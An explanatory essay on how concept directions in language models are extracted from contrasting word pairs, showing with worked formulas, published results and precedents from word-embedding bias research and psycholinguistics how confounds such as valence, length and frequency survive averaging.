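# Confounds in concept directions extracted from single-word pairs

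## How is a concept direction extracted from two words?

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers, called activations, that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as honesty or sadness. They usually find it by running the model on two prompts that differ in the concept, recording the activations for each, and subtracting one set from the other. In the simplest version, the prompts are identical except that one contains "honest" where the other contains "dishonest". The resulting direction is a list of a few thousand numbers. Researchers compare the model's activations with this list to judge how honest an answer is, or add the list to the activations to make the answers more honest.

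Subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share and keeps every difference, and two words rarely differ in only one way. Compared with "honest", "dishonest" expresses blame rather than praise, has a negative prefix, is longer, appears less often in English text, and prompts the model to play a different sort of character. Any other property that differs along with the concept under study is a confound, and a vector from one word pair may contain several confounds in unknown proportions.

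Earlier work on word2vec, a method that assigns each word one fixed vector, had shown that adding and subtracting word vectors could complete some analogies. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, applied similar arithmetic inside a running language model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the wider approach and developed it in detail for honesty. In early 2025, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues surveyed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They describe the field as a pipeline with two steps. The first, where the trouble with word pairs starts, is to identify how the model represents a concept, and the second is to use that knowledge to control what the model writes.

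### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A short common word is often one token, but a longer one may take several, as in Zou and colleagues' example "truth-ful-ness". The model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's existing vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, the older model on which Turner and colleagues ran many of their tests, an activation has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next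 token.

Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so a word near the start of a prompt can affect the activations of every token after it. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so a researcher can also add a vector at some layer, and the later layers will process the sum.

### From two prompts to one vector

In the honesty template of Zou and colleagues, the user's message tells the model to "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world". A second version replaces "an honest person" with "a dishonest person". In both versions, the researchers fill in the assistant's reply with only true statements from an existing dataset, rather than having the model write it.

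For example, the researcher cuts the statement "The Earth orbits the Sun" after each token to get "The", "The Earth", "The Earth orbits" and so on. The researcher puts each of these beginnings once after the honest instruction and once after the dishonest one, runs the model on both texts, and saves the activation of the last token at a chosen layer. For "The Earth", this gives two activations at "Earth", one under an honest persona and one under a dishonest persona.

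The last token is the same word in both prompts, so its embedding cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference must have come from the persona phrase through attention. This difference is small. Clark (2026), whose steering method *AntiPaSTO* starts from the same kind of prompts, puts the shared part of the two activations at about 95%. The last token is still useful because the model would continue the two texts differently, and some of the information that determines each continuation should already be present there.

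Write hᵢ⁺ for the activation at the end of the i-th honest prompt, hᵢ⁻ for its dishonest partner, and dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ for the difference. With N pairs, the simplest way to get a single vector is the difference of means:

v = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding this vector to the negative activations brings them as close to their positive partners, measured by mean squared distance, as any fixed vector can. The theorem concerns the whole difference between the two sides and doesn't identify which part of it is honesty.

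Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Standard PCA first centres the points by subtracting their mean. Applied to the differences, with m for their mean, it returns

v = the unit vector w that makes Σ (w · (dᵢ − m))² as large as possible

Centring the differences before PCA removes their mean m, which is the difference of means and the part that all the pairs have in common. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the four differences are (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, −1) and (3, 1). In all four differences, going from dishonest to honest adds 3 to the first number. After centring, they become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, −1) and (0, 1), so PCA returns the second axis, which is the noise.

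To avoid this, Zou and colleagues multiply each difference by (−1)ⁱ, so that every other one points the opposite way. In the invented case, flipping the second and fourth gives (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). Their mean is zero. Centring now removes nothing, and the direction of greatest variation is the first axis, as it should be. In general the flipped differences average out to roughly zero, and since PCA squares the projections the minus signs have no further effect. PCA then maximises

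Σ (w · dᵢ)² = N (w · m)² + Σ (w · (dᵢ − m))²

The first term on the right grows as the direction aligns with the shared shift. Centred PCA would use only the second term. When the shared shift is large compared with the scatter, the first principal component and the difference of means point in nearly the same direction.

Some published criticism of PCA applies only when the sign flip is missing. Im and Li observe that if all the differences are identical, their first principal component is undefined, because they have no variance. This is true of the formula they give, which has no sign flip, but with the flip the same data would yield the right direction. In their tests the difference of means beat PCA by a wide margin, for instance 85.7% against 64.3% average probability on the desired answer for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Those tests used pairs of answered multiple-choice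 questions, not single-word pairs, and a missing flip may explain part of the margin. In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad held one prompt constant on the positive side and used many different words on the negative side. Centred PCA returned the main direction of variation among the negative words and nothing of the concept. Vectors from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference of means.

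Zou and colleagues normalise the differences before PCA. A principal component has no natural sign, so they use the examples' labels to decide which end is "honest". They find that between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.

### Bare words, templates and averages

The honesty template is one of three ways researchers turn words into vectors, and each measures something slightly different.

Turner and colleagues used the bare words "Love" and "Hate" as prompts, with no template. They padded the shorter prompt until both had the same number of tokens, subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the activations of the user's prompt. The method needs only one pair, without averaging. In their example, GPT-2-XL continues "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered and with a declaration of love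 when steered. Zou and colleagues tried the same two words as one of several ways to get a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is. Because the activations come from the contrasting words themselves, the difference directly reflects the identity of those words. The extreme case is to subtract the embeddings before any layer has acted on them. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AutoLexSteer* as a baseline for steering a model from one noun towards a related one. It scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.28 for vectors they took from a middle layer after the model had processed lists of clues to each noun.

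With a persona template, researchers insert each word into a phrase such as "an honest person" and take the activations from later tokens. The software package repeng, which its author introduced in the blog post vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, made this version popular. The post follows Zou and colleagues closely, using about 300 simple true facts cut off at every possible length, but it replaces "dishonest" with "untruthful". Both "honest" and "untruthful" take "an", which is built into the template, so the article no longer differs, but the two words no longer share a stem. The post tests the vector by asking Mistral-7B what to tell the boss after a late party. Adding the vector produces advice to be honest. Subtracting it at the same strength produces a suggestion to tell the boss that the sky was green, while subtracting it at a somewhat lower strength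 produces the more plausible lie that the party was a work event.

A code comment in the same post contains an early description of the confound problem. For a vector about psychedelic drugs, the author contrasts "high on psychedelic drugs" with "sober from psychedelic drugs", because "sober" alone would mix the vector up with alcohol. The author therefore kept the two phrases as parallel as possible, but did not apply the same scrutiny to "honest" and "untruthful", where an unwanted association is harder to spot than the link between "sober" and alcohol.

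The remaining construction has no opposite word. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, wanted vectors for 50 random words, among them "dust", "poetry" and "secrecy", to inject into Anthropic's Claude models and see whether the models would notice. The prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the word. Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply and subtracted the average activation for other words in the same prompt:

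v = h(word) − average of h(other words)

Such a vector represents whatever distinguishes one word from the comparison words, so it depends on the choice of comparison words. It also has no clear opposite. Subtracting an honest/dishonest vector should push towards dishonesty, but Lindsey notes that the negative of a "dust" vector has no obvious meaning.

### Reading, steering and the first results

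A researcher can use a finished vector in two ways. The first is as a reading vector, which scores any activation h by the dot product h · v. The score is high when the activation points the same way as the vector. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector this way. For each token, they added up the scores over the middle 20 layers, with the sign reversed so that a high score means dishonesty. The detector reacted to lies, but also to passages in which the model only talked about what would happen if it lied.

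Used as a steering vector, the same list of numbers enters the computation:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. A related operation, projection removal, deletes the part of the activation that lies along the vector: h′ = h − ((h · v)/(v · v)) v.

Much later work builds on the original honesty results, though they are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023. The reading vector distinguished honest from dishonest prompts with over 90% accuracy on examples it had not seen. Each of these prompts instructed the model to be either honest or dishonest, so the task was to detect which instruction the prompt contained. Any lasting trace of the words "an honest" or "a dishonest" would help with that, whether or not the trace had to do with honesty.

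For steering, Zou and colleagues turned to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into repeating common misconceptions. These are the percentages of correct choices for two sizes of the LLaMA-2-Chat model:

| Model | No control | Reading vector | Contrast vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 34.1 | 47.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 42.4 | 54.0 |

The large gains came from the contrast vector, which is computed separately for each question by running the question through the model under both prompts and taking the difference. This takes more than three times the compute. The fixed reading vector gained 3.1 and 6.5 points. All of these runs used the prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" instead of the honest/dishonest template, and general instructions and responses instead of true statements. So the detection and steering results, often cited together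 as evidence for one honesty direction, come from different word pairs.

### Word pairs in 2025 and 2026

The two-word contrast is still in use, partly because tools have made it easy. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) presents a Python toolkit in which the user supplies two contrasting words or phrases, such as "filled with love" and "filled with hate". The software inserts each one after "Act as if you are extremely" and pairs them with a few hundred sentences. It can return either the difference of means or a principal component. The paper's formula for the principal component omits the centring, and this omission has the same effect as the sign flip.

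Researchers still often study honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, computes the difference between honest and dishonest prompts and uses it to train a model to shift its activations. Honesty scores rose, but the models still sometimes lied. Clark inserts "honest" and "dishonest" into templates with random sentences to make 800 pairs, and considers it an advantage that a person only has to choose the two words. In Clark's tests, adding a difference vector on its own fails entirely, so the method instead trains a small add-on to the model, using the difference between the two prompts as the axis along which the add-on should push. This may well steer models better, but the add-on also learns any confound in the word pair.

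Other papers have also used Lindsey's design. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies it to 500 concepts in the open model Gemma3-27B, with 100 unrelated nouns as the baseline. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) uses 821 nouns, most of them chosen to vary in concreteness and word frequency, two properties that psychologists routinely measure.

Other researchers use longer texts, and their results should be checked before being applied to word pairs. *SYNC* (2026) finds a persona direction by averaging activations over whole responses, on the grounds that a persona is a property of the whole response. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits, with the sentences in each pair matched for length, topic and syntax. Wang and colleagues still target single words, but they derive the contrast from lists of clues and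 discard pairs of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens. They warn that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax, wording and framing, so the vector "may encode artifacts rather than the intended concept".

Matching of that sort is not possible inside the template of Zou and colleagues, where the entire contrast is "an honest" against "a dishonest". Even without a model to hand, an English speaker can see that the two phrases differ in:

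- the article, "an" or "a", a separate word that comes before the adjective and already narrows down what can follow;
- the opening sound of the adjective, a vowel in "honest" (the h is silent) and a consonant in "dishonest", which is what forces the change of article;
- the prefix "dis-", which makes one word the negation of the other;
- length, with six letters and two syllables against nine letters and three;
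- possibly the number of tokens, if the model's vocabulary has "honest" as one piece and splits "dishonest", in which case every later token also moves along by a place;
- frequency, since "honest" is much the commoner word;
- range of use, since "honest" also occurs in set phrases such as "to be honest" and "an honest mistake", which have no counterpart with "dishonest";
- valence, one word being a compliment and the other an accusation;
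- the role on offer, which for "honest" is close to how a chat model ordinarily behaves and for "dishonest" is a part that it may resist playing;
- the fit with the rest of the prompt, because a true statement is what one expects from an honest person and a surprise from a dishonest one;
- and honesty.

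## Why does averaging over many prompts leave the confound in place?

Averaging over many prompt pairs removes only what varies between them. Honesty vectors are usually computed from many pairs. The vgel.me post uses truncated facts to make thousands, but every pair contrasts the same two words. The prefix of "untruthful" and the positive connotation of "honest" are in every pair, so they remain in the average even though the amount of data makes the direction look well measured.

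### An additive model of the activation

Let h(w, t) be the activation at the last token when word w stands in template t. Here the template means all the text around the word, so 300 statements after the same instruction count as 300 templates. Suppose that each property of the word adds a certain amount of a fixed direction:

h(w, t) = concept(w) C + valence(w) V + negation(w) G + frequency(w) F + rest(w) + T(t) + e(w, t)

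C, V, G and F are the directions for the concept, valence, negation and word frequency, and the number in front of each is how much of it the word has. The vector rest(w) is everything else about the word, such as its length. T(t) is what the template contributes, and e(w, t) is noise that differs for each combination of word and template.

Subtracting the activation for "dishonest" from the activation for "honest" in the same template gives

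d(t) = Δconcept C + Δvalence V + Δnegation G + Δfrequency F + Δrest + e(honest, t) − e(dishonest, t)

where Δ stands for the difference between the two words. The template term T(t) has already gone, because it was the same on both sides. (If a researcher put the two words into different templates, T would cancel only on average, over many templates.) Averaging over K templates then divides the typical size of the noise by √K. The first five terms don't depend on t at all, so they come out of the average exactly as they went in.

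Suppose the two words differ twice as much in valence as in the concept, and that the valence direction V and the concept direction C are equally long and at right angles. The resulting vector then points more towards V than towards C. Averaging over ten thousand more prompts would only estimate the same mixture more precisely. Changing the steering strength α doesn't help either, since it multiplies every term equally.

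### One word pair or fifty

Adding word pairs does more than adding templates, at least against the accidents of particular words. To see how much, consider how far each difference reaches along one fixed direction, so that every prompt pair yields a single number. For word pair p in template t, write this number as

y(p, t) = δ + b(p) + e(p, t)

where δ is the shift that the concept produces in every pair, b(p) is whatever is peculiar to pair p, and e(p, t) is noise. If b has standard deviation σ_b and e has standard deviation σ_e, the average over P pairs in K templates each misses δ by a typical amount of

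√( σ_b²/P + σ_e²/(P K) )

K appears only in the second term. Set both standard deviations to 1 and give the researcher a budget of 500 prompt pairs:

| Word pairs | Templates for each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.06 |

With one word pair in 500 templates, the error is √(1 + 1/500), where the first term comes from the word pair and the second from the templates. Even a million templates would leave the error at about 1, because adding templates shrinks only the second term. Using fifty pairs in ten templates each reduces the error to √(1/50 + 1/500), or about 0.15, for the same amount of computing. Psycholinguists treat the words in an experiment as a sample from a larger set of words for much the same reason.

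The formula relies on the peculiarities of the pairs averaging out to zero. This is roughly plausible for length. "Honest" is shorter than "dishonest" and "kind" is shorter than "cruel", but "generous" is longer than "stingy" and "courageous" is longer than "timid". Valence does not average out, because the positive word names a virtue and is therefore the compliment in all four pairs, and in almost any other pair of virtue and vice a researcher is likely to think of.

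If b(p) averages B instead of zero, the typical error becomes

√( B² + σ_b²/P + σ_e²/(P K) )

With B = 0.5 and ten templates per pair, increasing the number of pairs from 50 to 5,000 reduces the error from 0.52 to 0.50, because the additional pairs remove only the part of the error that was already small.

Narrow concepts also have too few pairs. English has "truthful" and "untruthful", "sincere" and "insincere" and a few more, but nowhere near fifty good pairs for honesty. A researcher who fills out the list with pairs like "kind" and "cruel" changes what δ stands for, because the pairs now share a contrast between virtue and vice rather than honesty, and that contrast is very hard to distinguish from valence.

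### When word and template interact

The additive model assumes that a word contributes the same thing in every context. This is at best an approximation, because a transformer's layers are not linear and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. For example, "honest" describes good character in "an honest person" but only good faith in "an honest mistake".

Interactions also arise inside the honesty template of Zou and colleagues, where a true statement clashes with a dishonest speaker. Neither the word "dishonest" nor the statement produces this clash alone, so no term of the sum covers it. One can add a term I(w, t) for such effects and split it into its mean over the templates used and the variation around that mean. The variation shrinks like noise as more templates are averaged, but the mean stays in the vector and looks like a property of the word. Since every statement in the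 honesty template is true, the clash occurs in all the prompt pairs, and switching to other true statements would not remove it. Adding false statements or using a different instruction could change it.

Some templates may also stretch or shrink the difference for every word pair, for instance if one instruction makes the model play the role more strongly. Reusing the same ten templates for all 50 pairs then adds a tenth of this effect's variance to the squared error. If the effect's standard deviation is also 1, the error rises from 0.15 to about 0.35. Reducing this part of the error would take more varied templates rather than more word pairs.

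### A consistent direction for the wrong thing

Contrasts between longer texts give the clearest evidence from language models that the choice of comparison matters. In some question-answering tests, Zou and colleagues built each vector from 3 to 25 randomly chosen examples and averaged the accuracy over ten such draws. They note that a small fraction of runs may score far below the average when the sample happens to include superficial features that the first principal component captures. On TruthfulQA, the 13B model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over 15 trials, with examples drawn at random from a set of school science questions.

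A confound that changes from one sample to the next is comparatively harmless. Results differ between runs, so the researcher can see that something is wrong, and a larger sample will help. But if the confound is built into the contrast, the results agree across all runs, so they don't reveal the problem, and a larger sample won't remove it.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such agreement can be. They computed a direction for correct answers in two ways from 50 multiple-choice science questions. Both started with the activation at the end of a question with its correct answer. One subtracted the activation for the same question with the answer left blank, and the other subtracted the average activation for the same question with its wrong answers. They then scored each candidate answer to new questions by the dot product of its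 activation with the direction, and picked the highest. Each question had three wrong answers, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The baseline is to pick the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Baseline | Correct minus blank | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

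A correct answer differs from a blank both in being correct and in being an answer. The second difference is present in every question and dominates the average, so the direction mostly captures what Armstrong and colleagues call "answer-ness". Subtracting wrong answers instead of blanks cancels this component, because wrong answers are also answers.

The contrast with blanks gave a nearly useless direction, yet that direction was far more consistent than the useful one from the contrast with wrong answers. Armstrong and colleagues divided the length of the average difference by the typical standard deviation of a single number in the activation. This ratio was between 27 and 49 for the contrast with blanks and between 8 and 10 for the contrast with wrong answers. Both ranges overstate the consistency, because the length adds up over all the numbers in an activation. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where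 an activation has 1,536 numbers, an average over 50 examples of pure noise would have a ratio of about √(1536/50), or 5.5. The ratio for the useful direction was only modestly above this noise level, while the ratio for the nearly useless one was far above it.

The blogger bamdad found a similarity of 0.98 between difference-of-means vectors from two halves of the data. This shows that the estimate is repeatable, but vectors consisting entirely of valence could be just as similar.

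Increasing the number of questions from 50 to 100 did not help either. The better direction's accuracy stayed at 60.6% in Qwen and fell from 67.8% to 65.6% in Gemma. The one exception to the general pattern was a layer of Llama-3.2-1B where the two directions nearly coincided, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). There, the contrast with blanks did slightly better, at 58.0% against 53.2%. This did not happen at any of the layers tested in the other two models.

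Even the better contrast did not yield one general direction for correctness. Armstrong and colleagues repeated it with school biology questions and with TruthfulQA. The original direction and the two new ones were nearly perpendicular to each other in Llama and Qwen, with cosine similarities below 0.15 in absolute value, and partly aligned in Gemma.

### Vectors built against baseline words

The comparison is easier to overlook when it is a long list of other words. For the experiments in which Claude models had to notice an injected concept, Lindsey took the activation for each concept word, h(word), and subtracted b, the average activation over 100 baseline words. Using another list with average b′ would add the same vector, b − b′, to every concept vector. A badly chosen baseline therefore gives all the concept vectors a shared component unrelated to their individual concepts.

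Most of the 100 baseline words name concrete things, usually in the plural, such as desks, jackets and bicycles. A few are abstract, such as justice and patience. "Sadness" differs from most of these words in being abstract, singular, unpleasant and an emotion, so the vector includes those properties as well as sadness itself. If the baseline were other unpleasant emotions, such as fear and anger, most of these properties would cancel, leaving more of what is particular to sadness.

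Averaging over 100 words makes b quite stable, but the other side of the subtraction is a single word in a single template, "Tell me about". For one word pair in one template, the sampling error formula gives √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, which is worse than any row of the table. Adding more words to the baseline wouldn't change this. It would only bring b closer to the average of the population the words come from, which here is household objects and landscapes.

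These vectors clearly contain information about their words, since Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. How much of the result depends on the baseline list is less clear. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Lindsey gives only one baseline list, and if it was also used for these nouns, their vectors shared a component for being abstract rather than concrete. The vectors may also have been longer, since these nouns lay further from the baseline average, and a longer vector changes the model's activations more at the same nominal strength. Either difference could have made the vectors easier to notice.

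To test whether the choice of baseline words matters, one could rebuild the vectors against a list of abstract nouns or verbs and run the same trials. If the model named each concept about as often as before, the choice would matter little. If the success rates changed, some of the apparent differences between concepts would come from the baseline.

Lindsey accepts that the vectors may have meanings for the model besides the intended one, and suggests extracting them using several strategies. The follow-up study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a single linear confound cannot account for the model's ability to detect an injection. This is evidence against one shared component explaining the whole effect, but the baseline could still influence each vector.

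### The precedent from word embeddings

Researchers met the same problem some years earlier in word embeddings such as word2vec, which involve no templates. To measure gender bias, they subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and checked which end of the resulting direction each profession was closer to. The choice of words used to define the direction, known as seed words, strongly affected the results.

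*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows this with the words "door" and "curtain". It uses WEAT, a standard association test that compares a word's cosine similarities to two sets of seeds. With "masculine" and "feminine" as seeds, "door" came out as more male than "curtain". With "man" and "woman", it came out as more female. By the test's measure, both results were highly significant and had the largest possible effect size. This was partly a flaw in the test, which divides the difference between the two target words by their standard deviation. With only two words, that ratio is always at its maximum, however small the difference.

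Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that word frequency can affect bias scores through the way cosine similarity is calculated. The squared length of a word2vec vector depends roughly linearly on the logarithm of the word's frequency, and cosine similarity divides by the vector's length. As a result, a word equally associated with both seed words will still seem biased unless the seeds are equally common. "Man" and "woman" are close enough in frequency in most collections of text, but they warn that this may not hold for vaguer sets, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

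As a replacement, they proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA), the dot product of a word's vector with the seed difference scaled to length 1. They argued that using "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" to define the direction would hardly matter, as long as the two differences were roughly the same. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) swapped one pair for the other in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* and scored 320 professions. The sign of the bias flipped for 91 of them, or 28%.

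In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took ten gender pairs from earlier work, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "gal" and "guy", and used each pair to label every profession male or female. They measured agreement between the pairs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.45 for the measure underlying WEAT, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for a measure based on a word's neighbours. Under the first two measures, only about a quarter of the professions received the same label from all ten pairs. RIPA labelled "surgeon" male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Capitalising the words in a pair also changed many labels, and for "gal" and "guy" the agreement between the lower-case and capitalised versions was almost zero.

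These ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.00 for random pairs of differences. Suppose each difference consists of a common part and a part of its own, and that the separate parts are equally long and at right angles to each other and to the common part. A similarity of 0.5 then means that each pair's own part is as long as the common part. Any single difference would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the common direction, while the average of all ten would reach 0.95. Averaging would thus have made the measure much steadier, but it would not have shown whether the common part was gender alone or gender together with something else that all ten pairs share.

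Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, asked where such words come from. They collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers and found that seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier work on bias. Some sets contained the bias they were meant to help measure. A set for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which would make domestic work look female in any text. A set for unpleasantness included "cancer", which some texts may mention more often in connection with particular groups.

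To test how much the choice of seed words mattered, Antoniak and Mimno trained 20 embedding models on resampled versions of each of several text collections. They measured how similar six published sets of female words were to unpleasant words. The results were consistent across sets in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history books and biographies, so a scholar comparing how the two genres portray women could reach different conclusions with different seed words.

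They also kept the same seeds but shuffled which male word went with which female word. The method they were testing runs PCA on each pair's two words, centred on their midpoint, which has the same effect as flipping the signs of the differences. One component clearly dominated with the original gender pairs, but not after shuffling. For pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling produced a component that explained more variance than the one from the intended pairing. Shuffling doesn't change the difference of means, because the sum of the differences is one list's total minus the other's, however the words are paired. It does change how the differences scatter around that mean, which also affects PCA.

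van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022, *[Re] Badder Seeds*) rebuilt the experiments from the published description, since the original code was not public, and reproduced most of the results. One finding depended on the text collection. Antoniak and Mimno had reported that the more similar the two seed sets are, the less variance the direction explains, with a correlation of −0.67 for randomly generated sets. van der Togt and colleagues also found a negative correlation in Wikipedia and New York Times articles, but in the book reviews it was near zero or slightly positive.

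These figures come from fixed word vectors. A language model's activations depend on context, so the figures do not carry over directly. Antoniak and Mimno still expect the problem to extend to contextual models. They cite 2019 work by Sedoc and Ungar, who compared classes of seed words, such as names and pronouns, in contextual embeddings. Different classes gave different directions, and some directions meant to represent gender captured age instead.

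## How do psycholinguists compare words that differ in several ways at once?

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, face the same problem with human participants. In the lexical decision task, a standard experiment, a participant sees a string of letters and presses a button to indicate whether it is a word. People take longer to recognise rare words than common ones, and long words than short ones. So if the negative words in an experiment, such as "shark", are rarer and longer on average than the positive words, such as "beach", people will respond more slowly to the negative words on average even if valence has no effect.

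Psycholinguists compare average response times for two lists of words, which is the same operation as taking a difference of means, with response times in place of activations. To isolate one property, they either choose lists that match on every other property, or measure the other properties and estimate how much each contributes. Both approaches need many words and an analysis that treats those words as a sample from a larger population.

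### Words as a random sample

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that researchers in the field commonly tested whether their results would hold for new participants, but not for new words. He called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An analysis treats words as "fixed" if it assumes that the words in the experiment are the only ones of interest. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a whole class of words, such as negative words, and a list of 40 is only a sample of that class.

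Suppose that words differ in how long people take to recognise them, with a standard deviation of 80 ms, for reasons unrelated to valence. Two lists of n words will then differ by a typical amount of

80 × √(2/n) ms

This is 18 ms for lists of 40 words and 51 ms for lists of five. *Automatic vigilance for negative words in lexical decision and naming* (Estes and Adelman, 2008) gives lists of five as an example of the small samples in earlier work on emotional words. Testing more participants would not shrink this accidental gap, just as adding templates does not help with a single word pair. The 80 ms is realistic. Kuperman (2015) drew lists of 40 English words for *Virtual experiments in megastudies*, and the words' average times in an American database had standard deviations between about 75 and 124 ms, though part of that spread is measurement noise.

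Herbert Clark proposed a test that takes both kinds of sampling into account. Researchers calculate an F statistic, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance, in two ways. For F₁ they average over words and look at the variation between participants. For F₂ they average over participants and look at the variation between words. They then combine the two:

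min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

With a few dozen participants and words, F must be at least about 4 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If F₁ is 9 and F₂ is 5, each is significant on its own, but min F′ is 45/14, or about 3.2, which is not significant.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, checked these tests on simulated data. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. The combined test avoided this, but was too strict when the words varied little or all participants responded to the manipulation in much the same way. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that researchers often misunderstood the critique. If an experimenter has matched the words carefully, for example, differences between words contribute less to the difference between conditions,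 so F₁ is less misleading.

Most psycholinguists have since moved to mixed-effects models, which Baayen, Davidson and Bates popularised in the field in 2008. These models use every single response instead of averages. A simple one for participant s and word i is

RT(s, i) = β₀ + β₁ negative(i) + u(s) + w(i) + e(s, i)

Here RT is the reaction time, and negative(i) is 1 for negative words and 0 for the rest. The term u(s) is how much slower participant s is than average, w(i) is how much word i slows responses relative to the average word for reasons other than valence, and e(s, i) is noise. The model treats both u and w as random draws, so the uncertainty about β₁, the effect of valence, allows for new participants and new words. Researchers can also let the effect of valence vary across participants.

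None of this removes a systematic confound. The model assumes that w(i) averages zero for both negative words and other words. If negative words are generally rarer, their average w(i) is above zero, which biases the estimate of β₁ just as B biases the word-pair calculation.

### The words in emotional Stroop experiments

The best-documented case of such a bias comes from the emotional Stroop task. In the original Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. The emotional version compares negative words like "slum" with neutral words like "hat", and people tend to be slower with the negative ones. Psychologists took this as a sign that unpleasant meanings capture attention, and used the task to study attention in patients with emotional disorders.

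Fackrell, Edmondson-Jones and Hall (2013) point out in *A Controlled Approach to the Emotional Dilution of the Stroop Effect* that the original Stroop task uses the same few colour names in both conditions, so the words cannot differ between them. The emotional version uses a different set of words in each condition, with no overlap.

Larsen, Mercer and Balota (2006) therefore examined 1,033 words from 32 published emotional Stroop studies: 322 negative, 393 neutral, 240 positive and 78 related to a particular disorder. The negative words were longer and less frequent than the neutral ones, and they had fewer orthographic neighbours (words that differ by one letter, such as "cat" and "hat"). All three differences should make the negative words slower to process. According to Fackrell and colleagues' account of the results, 21 of the 32 studies used lists that were unbalanced for frequency,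 17 for neighbours and 16 for length.

Larsen, Mercer and Balota then used the English Lexicon Project to look up how quickly people recognise these words when there is no ink colour to name. For that project, Balota and colleagues (2007) collected lexical decisions from 816 participants on 40,481 words and as many nonwords. People recognised the negative words more slowly than the neutral ones, but the difference disappeared when the analysis included length, frequency and number of neighbours.

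This was damaging, but it did not show that the emotional Stroop effect was an artefact, because nobody in the database was naming colours. Fackrell and colleagues tested the effect with 45 participants and 192 words, in a version of the task with a colour name above or below each word. They matched one set of neutral words to the negative words on frequency, length and arousal (how exciting or calming a word is). People still named colours more slowly for the negative words (p = 0.033), which is fairly weak evidence that some of the effect remains after matching. In later experiments, described in *The Stroop legacy* (2023), Crossfield and Damian matched emotional and neutral words on several properties. Performance depended mostly on how concrete the words were and how varied their contexts were.

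### Are people slower to recognise negative words?

The lexical decision results started a longer dispute. Estes and Adelman suspected that Larsen, Mercer and Balota had missed an effect because their labels "negative", "neutral" and "positive" came from 32 studies with different criteria. Estes and Adelman instead used the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), in which people rated 1,034 words from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). They found 1,011 of these words in their other databases and estimated the effect of valence while controlling for length, frequency, neighbours, arousal and the number of documents in which each word occurs.

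People responded about 15 ms more slowly to negative words than to positive words in lexical decision, and 10 ms more slowly when reading them aloud. Valence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in response times in either task. In the same analysis of lexical decisions, each additional letter added about 14 ms. If the words in one list were one letter longer on average than those in another, that could therefore produce nearly all of the 15 ms difference, even if valence had no effect.

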